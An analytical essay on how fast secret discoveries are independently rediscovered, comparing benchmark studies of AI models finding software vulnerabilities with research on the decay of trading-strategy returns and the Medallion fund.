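Duplicate reports don't prove that two AI agents will usually find the same things. Suppose a single search has a 1 percent chance of finding a particular flaw. If researchers run 300 such searches in a day, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one finds it and an 80 percent chance that at least two do. The maintainers also never hear about the searches that failed. To learn how much AI systems' findings overlap, we need tests that count the failures too.

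### Tests that hand over the right file

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found flaws in several widely used programs. The following month, David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested whether three other models could find six flaws linked to Mythos. They gave each model three attempts at each flaw and supplied the file or files containing it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in five of its 18 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in one and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none.

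GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, but on only two of the flaws. It also found a third while looking for a different flaw in the same file. No model found the other three. The models rarely failed to report something, though. They reported 53 suspected flaws in total, and their usual mistake was to settle early on a plausible candidate other than the one Mythos had found.

The result for Claude is doubtful. The model identifier that David and Gervais give is dated May 2025 and seems to belong to Claude Opus 4, a much older model than Opus 4.7. The searches were also limited to 15 minutes per stage, whereas Anthropic had described a large campaign with many agents working in parallel. Three failures are weak evidence of what a determined rival could do. If a model has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw on each attempt, it will fail three times in a row 73 percent of the time, but a rival who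 makes 50 attempts will almost certainly succeed.

A larger test found much more rediscovery. An AI system built by AISLE, a security company, has found more than 280 publicly recorded flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's researchers, tested whether ten small, cheap models could find 95 of these again. For each flaw, a model received between one and seven files, including the flawed one, and made four passes. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95. Together, the ten models found 84 in passes where they first prepared a short security briefing on the code, and 85 when passes without a briefing are also counted.

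The models mostly succeeded and failed on the same flaws. With the briefing, all ten models found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11. If each model's successes had been independent of the others', we would expect fewer than one flaw in either group. The programming language explains part of this. Of the 21 flaws every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP, the languages of many web applications. Nine of the 11 every model missed were in C, which programmers use for more basic software such as encryption libraries.

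These results probably overstate how often the same models would find the flaws unaided. The models received files totaling a median of 911 lines, while a whole program may have hundreds of thousands. The flaws were also public by then, so some models may have been trained on descriptions of them. However, none of the ten was a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), and a stronger one might have found more.

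### Searches with less help

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, avoided the problem of public answers by searching a working program whose flaws nobody had published. A quick automatic scan picked out about 150 suspicious files, and each of 24 models then investigated them twice. After checking the reports, Galea Curmi and Wilde counted 265 distinct security flaws. The most productive model, GLM-5.3, found 160 of them over its two runs. Only 38 of the 265, or 14 percent, were found by just one model.

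A discovery by one AI system seems to have little chance of staying private when 23 rivals are also searching. The risk from any one rival making one search is small, because an average run found only about a quarter of the 265 flaws. Still, 38 flaws had a single finder, when we would expect fewer than two if every flaw had been equally easy for every model. Some discoveries are therefore much harder to repeat than others, as the human records in the previous section also suggested.

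The models also reported 511 ordinary programming errors, which had no effect on security. About 35 percent of these were each found by only one model. The models had instructions to look for security flaws, so this may be another sign that rivals overlap more on what they are all trying to find.

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models much less help. They told seven models the name of a Windows component and asked for every flaw that could crash it, with no hint about where to look. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models had to work from the finished program. Each model searched 12 components once, averaging about a day per component.

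Kim and colleagues checked which flaws were still unfixed by trying the models' demonstrations on a version of Windows nine months newer than the one the models had searched. Demonstrations of 70 distinct flaws still worked, and only 16 of those flaws had been found by more than one model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found the most, about 46, but the other six models together found at least 24 that it missed.

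A rough calculation suggests that many more flaws remained undiscovered. Sol found at most 16, or 40 percent, of the flaws that the other models found. If it also found at most 40 percent of all such flaws, there were at least 115 in total, including at least 45 that none of the seven models found. With so many flaws available, two searchers can each find many and still rarely find the same one.

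| Test | Where the models had to look | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| David and Gervais | One or two files containing the flaw | At least one of three models found 3 of the 6 flaws linked to Mythos |
| Simecek and colleagues | One to seven files, including the flawed one | At least one of ten models found 84 of AISLE's 95 flaws |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde | About 150 files chosen by a scan | Two or more of 24 models found 227 of 265 flaws |
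| Kim and colleagues | A whole component | Two or more of seven models found 16 of 70 flaws |

The last two rows differ partly because of study design. Seven models have fewer chances to overlap than 24. The 70 Windows flaws also remained after nine months of updates, so they exclude any that other people had found and Microsoft had fixed. Overlap was probably higher among flaws that were easier to find.

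The Windows test also allows a more direct measurement, because Microsoft fixed 228 flaws in the 12 components during those nine months, and somebody had presumably found each of them. Searching without hints, the seven models together found 58, about a quarter. Sol found 37, or 16 percent. These figures are slightly high, because they count cases where Microsoft's fix blocked a model's demonstration without repairing the exact flaw the model had reported.

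The models were fairly good at choosing where to look, but they often failed to recognise the flaws there. On average, each model examined only 9 to 27 percent of the functions (small units of code) in a component, yet it examined 47 to 89 percent of the functions in which at least one of the seven models reported a flaw. For 77 of the 110 reports of unfixed flaws, another model had examined the same function by the same stage of its own search but never reported a flaw there. In one case, all six other models examined a function early in their searches and missed a flaw that GLM 5.3, one of the weaker models, found much later.

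### Two runs of the same model

An AI model rarely searches the same way twice, so the previous section's assumption that rivals with the same methods find everything at the same moment is too strong for AI agents. In AISLE's test, one pass found on average 68 percent of what the same model found in four. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, one run found between 68 and 91 percent of what a model found in two, depending on the model. Rivals running the same model are therefore more like several people with the same training than like a single searcher. They have similar chances of finding a given secret, but each search is a separate attempt, so early rediscovery is more likely than if they all succeeded or failed together.

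The most obvious findings recur the most. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Snyk, which sells a security scanner. Three Claude models examined ten small programs five times. Of the 158 findings that matched those of Snyk's scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs. But of the 161 that did not match, 80 appeared in only one run. Many of those may have been false alarms, so the figures do not show that a model's original discoveries are always unstable.

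Related models can also make the same mistake. One of the programs contained code that only imitated a database, and all 25 runs on it reported a database flaw that could not exist. In another program, all 25 runs reported what was probably a real flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed. Someone using one of these models could easily have thought this second finding was unusual because the standard tool had missed it, but everybody using a Claude model was likely to have it. For the same reason, a trader should probably not treat an idea as private just because older methods overlook it.

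Running several different models can find more flaws than running the best one repeatedly. In AISLE's test, one pass from each of four leading models found about 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four passes of the best one. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 for about half the cost. A rival can therefore partly make up for weaker models by combining several of them.

### What only a stronger model can find

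The studies suggest a distinction between common and capability-limited discoveries. Common discoveries are those that widely available models can make. Because thousands of people can run those models, several are likely to find the same thing soon. Capability-limited discoveries, which only a stronger model has a realistic chance of making, may stay private until rivals catch up.

Suppose 50 rivals use widely available models, and each finds a particular common secret at a rate of 5 percent a month. Their combined rate is 2.5 a month, so the expected wait until one of them finds it is about 12 days. A secret that earns $10 million a year would earn about $330,000 in that time. If the rivals' models cannot find the secret until a new generation arrives in six months, and the same rates apply after that, the secret lasts about 6.4 months and earns $5.3 million, of which $5 million comes before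 the new models arrive.

A holder who judges such a secret by its age can overestimate how long it will last. In the previous section's model, a secret that had survived a long search was probably hard to find and so likely to last. Here, after five months of failed searches by 50 rivals, the secret has only an 8 percent chance of lasting another two months. The failures show that the secret was too hard for the old models to find, but they aren't evidence about whether the new models will find it.

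The Windows test provides some evidence that common discoveries disappear quickly. Kim and colleagues counted 64 findings in the two most serious categories. Someone who knew all 64 in December 2025 would have had only 10 that still worked in September 2026. At a constant rate, half would have stopped working within about three and a half months, compared with about five years for the exploits in the RAND study of 2002 to 2016.

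The comparison is loose because Microsoft probably fixes serious flaws first, and because the 64 findings count a flaw once for each model that found it. The findings also include only flaws that 2026 models could find, so they are a good sample of common discoveries but a poor sample of all flaws. Of the 228 fixes that Microsoft released for these components between January and September, 171 came in the last three months. Kim and colleagues do not explain the increase, though wider use of AI to search for flaws is an obvious possibility.

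Searching has also become very cheap compared with what it may yield. Kim and colleagues spent about $26,000 on AI usage in their main comparison and valued the findings at $661,000, at the top rewards in Microsoft's bounty programme. That value is optimistic because Microsoft had already fixed many of the flaws and several models found the same ones. But if the true ratio is anywhere near that, more searchers should join, by Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, until extra searching hardly pays. The daily duplicates at Linux are roughly what so many searchers would produce.

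### How far ahead the leaders are

In Kim and colleagues' test, run mostly in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws, counting those that Microsoft had since fixed. Claude Opus 5 found 56 and Grok 4.7 found 25. The three open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, found between 13 and 19 each. Searching for longer would not necessarily have closed the gap. In the last third of their searches, Sol found 43 new flaws, Grok found one, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best of the open-weight models, found two.

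The models ranked differently when they had more help. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, GLM-5.3 found an average of 121 flaws per run and Claude Opus 5 found 76.5. In the Windows test, GLM-5.3 found 13 and Claude Opus 5 found 56. The tests used different software to run the models, so the comparison is not exact. A plausible explanation is that many models are good at inspecting files that a scan has already picked out, while the leaders are further ahead at the much harder task of searching a large program without its source code, running experiments and persisting for a whole day.

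Followers can sometimes catch up with better instructions instead of a better model. Galea Curmi and Wilde tried two sets of instructions on four models. When simply asked to look for flaws, GPT-5.5 found 80 per run and the older GLM-5.1 found 30.5. With detailed instructions about what to look for and which false alarms to avoid, GPT-5.5 improved only to 86.5, but GLM-5.1 rose to 71.5. GLM-5.1's share of false reports also rose, from 13 to 28 percent. So a holder whose advantage seems to rest on a stronger model may lose it when somebody publishes better instructions for a weaker one.

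These gaps are differences in results, which are hard to convert into months. One clue comes from David and Gervais's test, which showed that about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos's discoveries, another company's model could find three of the six flaws when given the right files. But the test didn't measure how long that model would have taken to find them in a blind search.

The most relevant rival may also be another leading company rather than a maker of open-weight models. If the second-best model is six weeks behind the best, a secret that only the best model is capable of finding may last only six weeks before a second company could find it. But that company might be the only other one able to find it for some time, and one rival usually reduces the holder's advantage much less than many rivals do.

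### Two companies and the same field of mathematics

Two leading AI companies made similar discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. In a joint statement published on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

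It is not publicly known whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. Their statement does not address this and names no algorithm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported for Axios that the discoveries were independent, but not whether they matched. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the first company to find weaknesses was the only one.

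If the weaknesses are the same, this would be strong evidence that a discovery beyond the reach of public models can be made again within months. If they are different, the case resembles the Windows test, where several models found valuable flaws in the same components but seldom the same flaws. Either way, both companies had reason to look at cryptography, because they test their models' abilities in that field before release. Anthropic had also produced attacks on other cryptographic schemes by July, which may have encouraged others to search.

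To make the discovery harder to repeat, Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models will not help people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A rival who can only rent those models may therefore be unable to find something the models could find. But every other laboratory learned from the announcement that there was something to find. The companies point out that there are also laboratories outside the United States, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

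The episode also showed that such knowledge can be worth money to people who don't want to break a code. As officials and companies issued their warnings that week, cryptocurrency prices fell sharply and security companies' shares rose sharply, according to Caputo and colleagues. Anyone who knew about the warnings a few days earlier could have profited from both movements without understanding the mathematics. That advantage would have worked only once, and it would have come from a leak rather than independent rediscovery.

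### From software flaws to profitable strategies

A person who finds a software flaw can usually prove it within minutes. Kim and colleagues ran each model's demonstration four times on fresh machines, for at most three minutes per run, and three quarters of the distinct findings caused a crash every time. Some cryptographic discoveries are just as easy to check. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that someone who finds an attack that fully breaks a scheme can send anyone the code to try. A subtle improvement to an existing attack is harder to verify, because even a computer-checked proof may prove the wrong statement, and often only an expert will notice.

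Most trading signals are more like the subtle improvement. If a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of S, its average excess return after T years will typically be about S√T standard errors above zero, where a standard error measures how far luck could move the average. Researchers often want at least two standard errors before they take a result seriously. Reaching that level takes 16 years for a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, four years for a ratio of 1, and one year for a ratio of 2.

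Past prices let an agent test many years of trading at once, but they also let it test many bad ideas. Out of 1,000 worthless signals, about 23 will reach two standard errors by luck. An agent that sets a stricter threshold to exclude these will also reject some real signals. So a rival can come across a holder's strategy, see a result no better than dozens of false ones, and reject it. Similarly, the Windows models examined the right function but failed to report the flaw.

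Noise therefore makes independent rediscovery slower in markets than in software, but mainly for weak signals. If a strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 5, its average return reaches two standard errors above zero in about two months of trading. It also stands out in past data, so a rival who tests it will probably recognise it. The most reliable strategies are also the easiest for rivals to confirm, so their holders are safer if the difficult part is thinking of the test or getting the data.

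People who find software flaws also behave differently from people who find profitable strategies. They often report the flaws, for a reward or for credit, and the maker's fix then makes each flaw useless to everyone, including finders who had kept it secret. Someone who finds a profitable strategy gains by staying silent, because silence keeps the strategy profitable and gives other searchers no clue about where to look. Several finders can therefore use the same strategy without knowing about one another, since no equivalent of the Linux security team receives all their reports and notices the duplicates.

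A holder in that position can learn about rivals only from falling profits, which have many possible causes, as they did in Jane Street's case. Researchers have the same difficulty. They can run 24 models on one program and count how many findings overlap, but they cannot ask trading firms what their AI agents have found.

Researchers could run the same experiment with past market data by giving many agents the same prices, asking each for its best strategies and measuring how similar the strategies are. But this would resemble the tests that supplied the right file, because the researchers would already have chosen the market and the data. A real trader has to decide whether to study Indian options, American shares or the price of electricity, and over which minutes or months. Some traders also hold records that no rival can see, such as their own past orders, and no agent, however capable,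 can find a pattern in data it doesn't have. All seven models in the Windows test, by contrast, had the same program to examine.

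## How long trading strategies have kept working

The best records of fading strategies come from finance journals. When academics publish a pattern that predicts share prices, every trader can read about it, so researchers know roughly when it stopped being secret and can compare returns before and after. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, did this for 97 patterns from 80 studies. On average, returns were 26 percent lower after the period each study covered, and 58 percent lower after publication.

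One well-known pattern is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. For most patterns, McLean and Pontiff ranked American shares by the relevant measure, then calculated the return from buying the fifth that the pattern favoured and betting against the fifth at the other end. This return averaged 0.58% a month over the years covered by the original studies.

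### Luck and the effect of publication

Some of the fall in returns would have happened even if nobody had read the studies. Academics tend to publish the patterns that did best, and some of those did well by luck. If a pattern's true average return is 40 basis points a month but it earned 58 in the years studied, we should expect only 40 afterwards.

Returns that came from luck disappear after the study's data end, but most traders cannot act on a study until it is published, which happened 56 months later on average. McLean and Pontiff used this gap to separate the effect of luck from the effect of trading, comparing each pattern's returns with its earlier returns.

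| Period | Average return per month (basis points) | Fall from the original return |
|---|---|---|
| Years the academics studied | 58.2 | |
| Later, but before publication | 43.2 | 26% |
| After publication | 24.5 | 58% |

Luck can explain at most the first 26 percent, and perhaps less, because some traders read drafts before publication and others may have found the patterns themselves. The remaining 32 points are therefore a minimum estimate of the effect of publication. If the patterns had only rewarded investors for taking risks, publication should have changed nothing, because investors would still have demanded the same reward.

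The last two rows show that a trader who had been using one of these patterns secretly would, on average, have seen the return fall from 43.2 to 24.5 basis points, or by 43 percent, once the pattern was published. This loss is surprisingly small, given that anyone could then read about the pattern. In Kyle's single-auction model, by contrast, a hundred traders who know an asset's value close 99 percent of the gap between its price and its value.

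Trading costs probably explain part of the difference. McLean and Pontiff did not subtract them from the returns, and returns after publication stayed higher for patterns in shares that were expensive or risky to trade. Some of the surviving 24.5 basis points was therefore probably never available as profit. But readers seem to have acted on the studies. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and traders bet more against shares that were overpriced according to the patterns.

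Returns fell unevenly after publication. For the first two years they stayed at about the level they had just before publication. In the third and fourth years they were more than 40 basis points below the original return, and from the sixth year onwards they were about 34 basis points below it. These figures are noisy, and McLean and Pontiff knew of no theory that predicts how long such a decline should take.

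Trading also became cheaper during these decades, which could have weakened all the patterns at once. To account for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each pattern's return with the average for all the patterns in the same month. The estimated fall after publication was still 53 percent.

### What a blind search could find

The academics who discovered these patterns usually had some economic reason to look for them. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) tested how much that reasoning helped by comparing published patterns with those found by a blind search.

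They started with 241 items from company accounts and added each company's market value. They divided each of these by up to 65 others, then did the same with the yearly change in each item. After removing duplicates, they had 29,315 ratios, such as the growth in a company's inventories divided by its assets the year before. For each of about 200 published patterns, they selected every ratio whose average return over the same years was more than two standard errors from zero, typically about 6,000 ratios. They then compared the later returns of these ratios with those of the published pattern.

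The published patterns kept 53 percent of their original return and the blindly chosen ratios kept 51 percent. The paper's December 2025 revision still concludes that a pattern's source, whether a journal or a blind search, makes little difference to its later returns.

Luck alone would not have produced this result. Chen and colleagues ran a similar search on the letters in companies' stock symbols, for instance by buying shares in every company whose symbol began with A and betting against those whose symbol began with B. The search selected portfolios that had done well in the past, but they earned about nothing afterwards. Company accounts evidently contained real patterns that a search could find without any understanding of economics.

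Chen and colleagues then searched only the years 1963 to 1980, when academics had published very few such patterns. The 20 strongest patterns they found all matched themes that appeared in journals later. For example, companies that invested heavily, issued a lot of shares or debt, or built up inventories tended to have poor returns afterwards. The best-known studies of these themes date from between 1996 and 2008. Another theme, surprises in earnings, was in print by 1984, at most four years after the search period ended.

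Someone who had run this search at the end of 1980 could have used the results for a long time. Returns did not decay on average from 1981 to 2004, though some items did better than before and others did worse. From 2005 onwards, 16 of the 20 items earned 20 to 50 percent of their 1963–1980 return.

### Why the patterns lasted, and what ended them

On one reading, valuable opportunities can go unused for decades, even when a simple search would find them. This reading is encouraging for anyone hoping to find one today.

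But few people could have run the search in 1980, when computing was expensive. In the gamma model, a secret's age is evidence that it is hard to find only if other people have been looking. These patterns were easy to find but lasted because hardly anybody looked. Now that anyone with a computer and the accounting data can test 29,000 ratios, a pattern this simple is unlikely to remain unused for another 24 years.

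Some traders may also have known about the patterns and found them unprofitable. Nineteen of the 20 results weight all companies equally, regardless of size, and small companies' shares are expensive to trade. In a wider test of the same ratios, Chen and colleagues sorted the strategies into five groups by past return. The returns of the lowest and highest groups shrank by 17 and 27 percent in the following year when companies were weighted equally, and by 57 and 60 percent when they were weighted by size. A large investor would therefore have earned much less than the headline results suggest.

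It is hard to tell what ended the good years. Chen and colleagues divided the history of the published patterns at three different dates:

| Where they split the history | Average date | Before (basis points per month) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of each study's data | February 2000 | 72 | 37 |
| Spread of fast internet | December 2004 | 71 | 31 |
| Date that best fits each pattern's returns | March 2001 | 80 | 25 |

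All three splits fit the data about equally well. Returns on a single pattern are so noisy that even a five-year average has a standard error of 45 basis points a month, which is larger than the drop in the first two rows.

One of their regressions is nevertheless evidence against publication as the cause of the decline. They scaled each pattern's original return to 100 basis points and estimated a general fall of 57 points after 2004. Allowing for this, the fall linked to the end of each study's own data shrank from 43 points to about 3 for patterns that academics had not explained as a reward for risk. McLean and Pontiff, whose data end in 2013, had found a large publication effect even after allowing for changes over time.

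Keeping a discovery out of print would protect it if patterns faded because traders read about them, but not if they faded because searching became easier and trading cheaper, since rivals would then find the pattern on their own. The blind search gives some support to the second explanation, because its ratios faded on average as much as the published patterns, though few of them ever appeared in a journal. But a trader who had read about one measure of investment might have tried several others, so publication could have weakened unpublished ratios too.

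### A strategy that reads headlines

Language models gave traders an easy new way to search the news for trades. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether news headlines were good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The headlines covered 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all after the model's training data ended. They tested a strategy of buying shares in companies with good news, betting against those with bad news, and changing positions every day.

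GPT-4 was very good at predicting the market's first reaction to news, but prices moved too quickly for anyone to profit from it. The strategy relied on prices continuing to move more slowly in the same direction over the next day or two, especially after bad news and in small companies' shares. Prices adjusted efficiently to earnings reports but took longer to reflect news about insiders' share dealings and specialised conferences. The October 2025 version of the paper reports a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 for GPT-4 over the whole period and 1.66 for the older GPT-3.5. Most of the simplest models lost money.

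The ratio for GPT-4 fell throughout the period:

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Typical error from luck |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

If the fall was steady, the ratio halved about once a year. Lopez-Lira and Tang think the fall may have come from more people using language models, but they call the evidence only "suggestive".

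That caution is justified. The last column shows how much luck typically moves a Sharpe ratio measured over T years, which is about 1/√T by the previous section's rule. The first and last Sharpe ratios differ by about twice the error we would expect from luck, so the decline was probably real, but its speed is very uncertain.

The dates also don't fit the explanation well. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, but the largest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, came almost entirely before the public could use either. Some firms had access to earlier language models, and others had long traded on news with older software, but widespread use of ChatGPT cannot explain that drop. The later drops may have a different cause, since traders could also read about the strategy after Lopez-Lira and Tang first posted their paper in April 2023.

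Trading costs also limit what this strategy could have earned. It made an average of 34 basis points a day before costs. For every dollar on each side, a trader who replaces the whole portfolio daily makes four dollars of trades, buying and selling a dollar of favoured shares and short-selling and buying back a dollar of shares to bet against. Costs of 8.5 basis points per dollar traded would therefore wipe out the profit.

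Under the square-root rule, if a share has daily volatility of 2 percent, an order for 0.18 percent of a day's volume costs enough to cancel the strategy's gain. If $1 million of the share changes hands each day, the break-even order is only about $1,800. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could use the strategy. A high Sharpe ratio before costs may therefore last for some time because few traders can profit from it.

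### A formula for the half-life

A strategy's half-life is the time in which its excess return falls by half. Meng and Chen give a formula for how AI trading might shorten it:

half-life = ln 2/(θ + δ).

Here θ is the monthly rate at which a signal would fade without AI, and δ is the extra rate that AI traders add. If the signal fades at a rate of θ + δ, the share left after t months is exp(−(θ + δ)t), which falls to one half at the time the formula gives.

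Meng and Chen set θ at 0.012 per month, which gives a half-life of 58 months, near the lower end of their range of five to seven years for markets before AI. They put the half-life in current markets at 18 months, which requires θ + δ to be 0.0385 per month, so δ must be about 0.0265.

In the model, the decay rate δ rises with the number of investors, the share of them using AI, how aggressively they trade and how similar their signals are. If their signals were half as similar and nothing else changed, δ would halve and the half-life would rise to about 27 months. A shared signal therefore loses its value faster in the model when rivals use similar AI systems.

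Meng and Chen's paper provides no independent evidence that signals now last 18 months. They take the 18 months as an input and calculate the parameter δ from it. Their finding that hedge fund returns fell comes from simulations they adjusted to match the shorter half-life. They also calibrated a model to filings covering 99.5 million real holdings, but the 42 percent rise in similarity they report is between simulated portfolios. They acknowledge this reliance on simulation and suggest ways to test the theory, such as comparing funds before and after the release of major language models.

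The figure for the years before AI, a half-life of 58 months, is also poorly supported. Meng and Chen attribute it to McLean and Pontiff, who estimated average declines in returns rather than a half-life. If a pattern's return halved every 58 months after publication, about 24 percent of it would remain after ten years. McLean and Pontiff found that returns more than five years after publication averaged 42 percent of the original, and their yearly figures show no steady decline towards zero.

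An 18-month half-life would also be hard to observe in a single published pattern. Chen and colleagues put the typical monthly volatility of such a strategy at 350 basis points. An 18-month average of its monthly returns would then have a standard error of about 82 basis points, which is more than the strategy's usual return. Researchers would have to average over many patterns to see the decline.

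Even if the 18-month figure were right, it would apply to signals that many AI investors already share. As long as only one trader knows a signal, the others cannot add to δ. The remaining rate, θ, would not quite describe a secret either, because Meng and Chen based it on patterns already published in journals.

### How similarly AI models trade

The danger to a shared signal depends on how alike AI traders are, and researchers have started to measure this. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) showed seven language models 64 market situations that differed in the gap between price and value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers first removed the part of each model's trades that the gap could explain, since sensible traders should all buy an underpriced asset, and then measured how closely the rest of the models'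 trades moved together.

Models that scored higher on general tests traded more alike. Two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, so switching to another company's model may not make a trader much more original. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the usual significance tests may overstate how certain the link between capability and similar trading is.

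About half of the variation in a single model's remaining trades was common to the group. Averaging more models cannot remove the common part, so even a very large group would be equivalent to only about two independent traders. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a stronger example from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which would mean an average correlation of about 0.68 between their errors.

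Ross and colleagues also let models trade in a simulated market where the asset's value jumped from $100 to $120 and then fell to $90. The models received a reliable estimate of the value. The price followed the value more closely as models replaced more of the traders who bought and sold at random. By trading on the same estimate, the models together removed the profit from it, much as the theory of competing informed traders predicts.

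The result reversed when every model also read commentary arguing that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. The average pricing error was five to seven times as large with only AI traders in the market as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 percent of the time. A trader who recognized that the commentary was wrong could profit in such a market from the mistake the others shared.

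So similarity between AI traders destroys the profit from what they all know, but it can create profit for someone who knows better. However, Ross and colleagues tested only how the models used relevant information they were given. In a real market, rivals have to find that information before they can use it, so the experiment covers only part of the problem a secret's holder faces.

### AI trading contests

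Contests come closer to testing whether AI models can find profitable strategies on their own. In *Quant-Arena* (2026), Qian, Jiang and colleagues asked nine models to write programs that choose Chinese shares. The models had detailed records of orders and trades for 3,042 companies. They could test up to five versions of a program on data from 2022 and 2023 before committing to one. Qian and colleagues then ran that version on data from 2024, which the models had not been able to use for testing, and subtracted trading costs, including price impact.

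The 38 runs tested the models at different levels of reasoning effort. Only one run, by GPT-6 Sol at medium effort, beat the market. It earned 18.4 percent, while an equal investment in every share would have earned 17.1 percent before costs. One narrow win in 38 runs is not evidence that the models can reliably beat the market.

Comparing the programs with the whole market is a little harsh, because most of them kept more than half of their money in cash. An account with 40 percent in average shares would have gained about 7 percent before costs. Eight of the 38 runs, all using OpenAI models, did better than that, but 25 made no profit.

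The programs contained some information about future prices. For six of the nine models, however, the best returns came from shares just below the top of the ranking. The programs bought only the 75 highest-ranked shares, so they missed most of the benefit. A ranking's overall accuracy was almost unrelated to how much money it made.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in the contest, which also counted risk and other measures. After seeing early versions of its trading program lose money in both test years, it added a rule to buy shares only when recent returns across the market were positive. The program then held cash on 75 percent of days in 2024 and avoided a fall of nearly 30 percent early in the year. It also missed much of the recovery, and finished with a gain of 10.7 percent. Avoiding a falling market can be useful, but rivals could easily find a rule this simple.

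Testing and revising the programs raised their average score by 10.4 points in the years the models could test, but by only 5.7 points in 2024. This is the same problem that McLean and Pontiff found in academic studies. The actual return improved for only four of the nine models, compared with programs they wrote in one attempt. The 2024 results may also be biased in the models' favour, because the models are recent enough that their training may have included news about Chinese shares that year.

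Live contests avoid that bias because nobody knows the future prices. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), 21 models traded for 50 days, and those with high general rankings did not necessarily trade better. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* similarly reports that models that explained finance well often struggled to trade on that knowledge. According to *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), leading models lost money in an earlier live test called DeepFund.

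Fifty days is far too short to identify a good trader. Even if all fifty were trading days, a model would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.5 for its average return to reach two standard errors above zero. If all 21 models had no skill, the luckiest would typically come close to that threshold. *AlphaForgeBench* adds that nobody can repeat a live contest under the same market conditions, and that the same model may make drastically different trades when run twice.

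Longer contests will help. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes one that had been running for two months by October 2025 and has no planned end. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would need until about 2029 for its average excess return there to be two standard errors above zero. Tests on past data are more plentiful but often less realistic. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of AI trading systems and found that only 47 reported their assumed trading costs.

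*LiveTradeBench* also found that models had distinct trading styles and took different amounts of risk. This does not contradict Ross and colleagues, because a cautious trader and a bold one can still make the same mistake at the same time, with orders of different sizes.

The best strategies may never appear in a public contest. Anyone can enter Quant-Arena, but entrants have to submit their strategy's program to a platform run by Einsia AI, which has its own proprietary trading strategy on the leaderboard. A firm whose AI agent had found a strategy worth $10 million a year would have little reason to enter.

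## The Medallion fund: three decades of returns from guarded methods

Published trading patterns have lost more than half their returns on average. The best-known exception to this kind of decline is the Medallion fund, whose methods Renaissance Technologies has never published. Jim Simons, a mathematician and former code breaker, founded Renaissance in 1982, and the fund began trading in 1988. The journalist Gregory Zuckerman revealed its yearly returns in *The Man Who Solved the Market*, his 2019 book about Simons.

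The finance professor Bradford Cornell analysed those returns that December in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* Whyte reports that, before fees, the fund averaged 66 percent a year from 1988 to 2018 and never had a losing year. After fees, it lost 4.1 percent in 1989, according to Fin24 (2016). Investors paid 5 percent of assets a year in fees, so the fund probably gained about 1 percent before fees that year.

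Cornell calculated that $100 invested in Medallion would have grown to $398.7 million over the 31 years, compared with $1,910 in American shares. Even an investor who picked the better of shares and Treasury bills every month would have ended with $331,288.

### Why nobody turned $100 into $398.7 million

Cornell's figure assumes that an investor paid no fees and left all profits in the fund. Fees alone, which rose over the years to 5 percent of assets plus 44 percent of profits, would greatly reduce it. A CFA Institute review of Zuckerman's book puts the return after fees at 39 percent a year. At that rate, $100 would grow to about $2.7 million in 31 years.

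Outsiders could not stay invested that long anyway. As Teitelbaum (2007) reported in *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets*, the fund stopped taking new money from them in 1993 and returned nearly all their capital about 12 years later. Employees can still invest, but the fund pays out its profits every six months, and in 2016 Renaissance kept its size between $9 billion and $10 billion. Simons had decided almost from the start that too much money would ruin the returns. A $10 billion fund that kept all its profits and grew at the rate behind Cornell's figure, about 63 percent a year, would hold more than $1.3 trillion after ten years, but its own trades would move prices enough to destroy its edge long before then.

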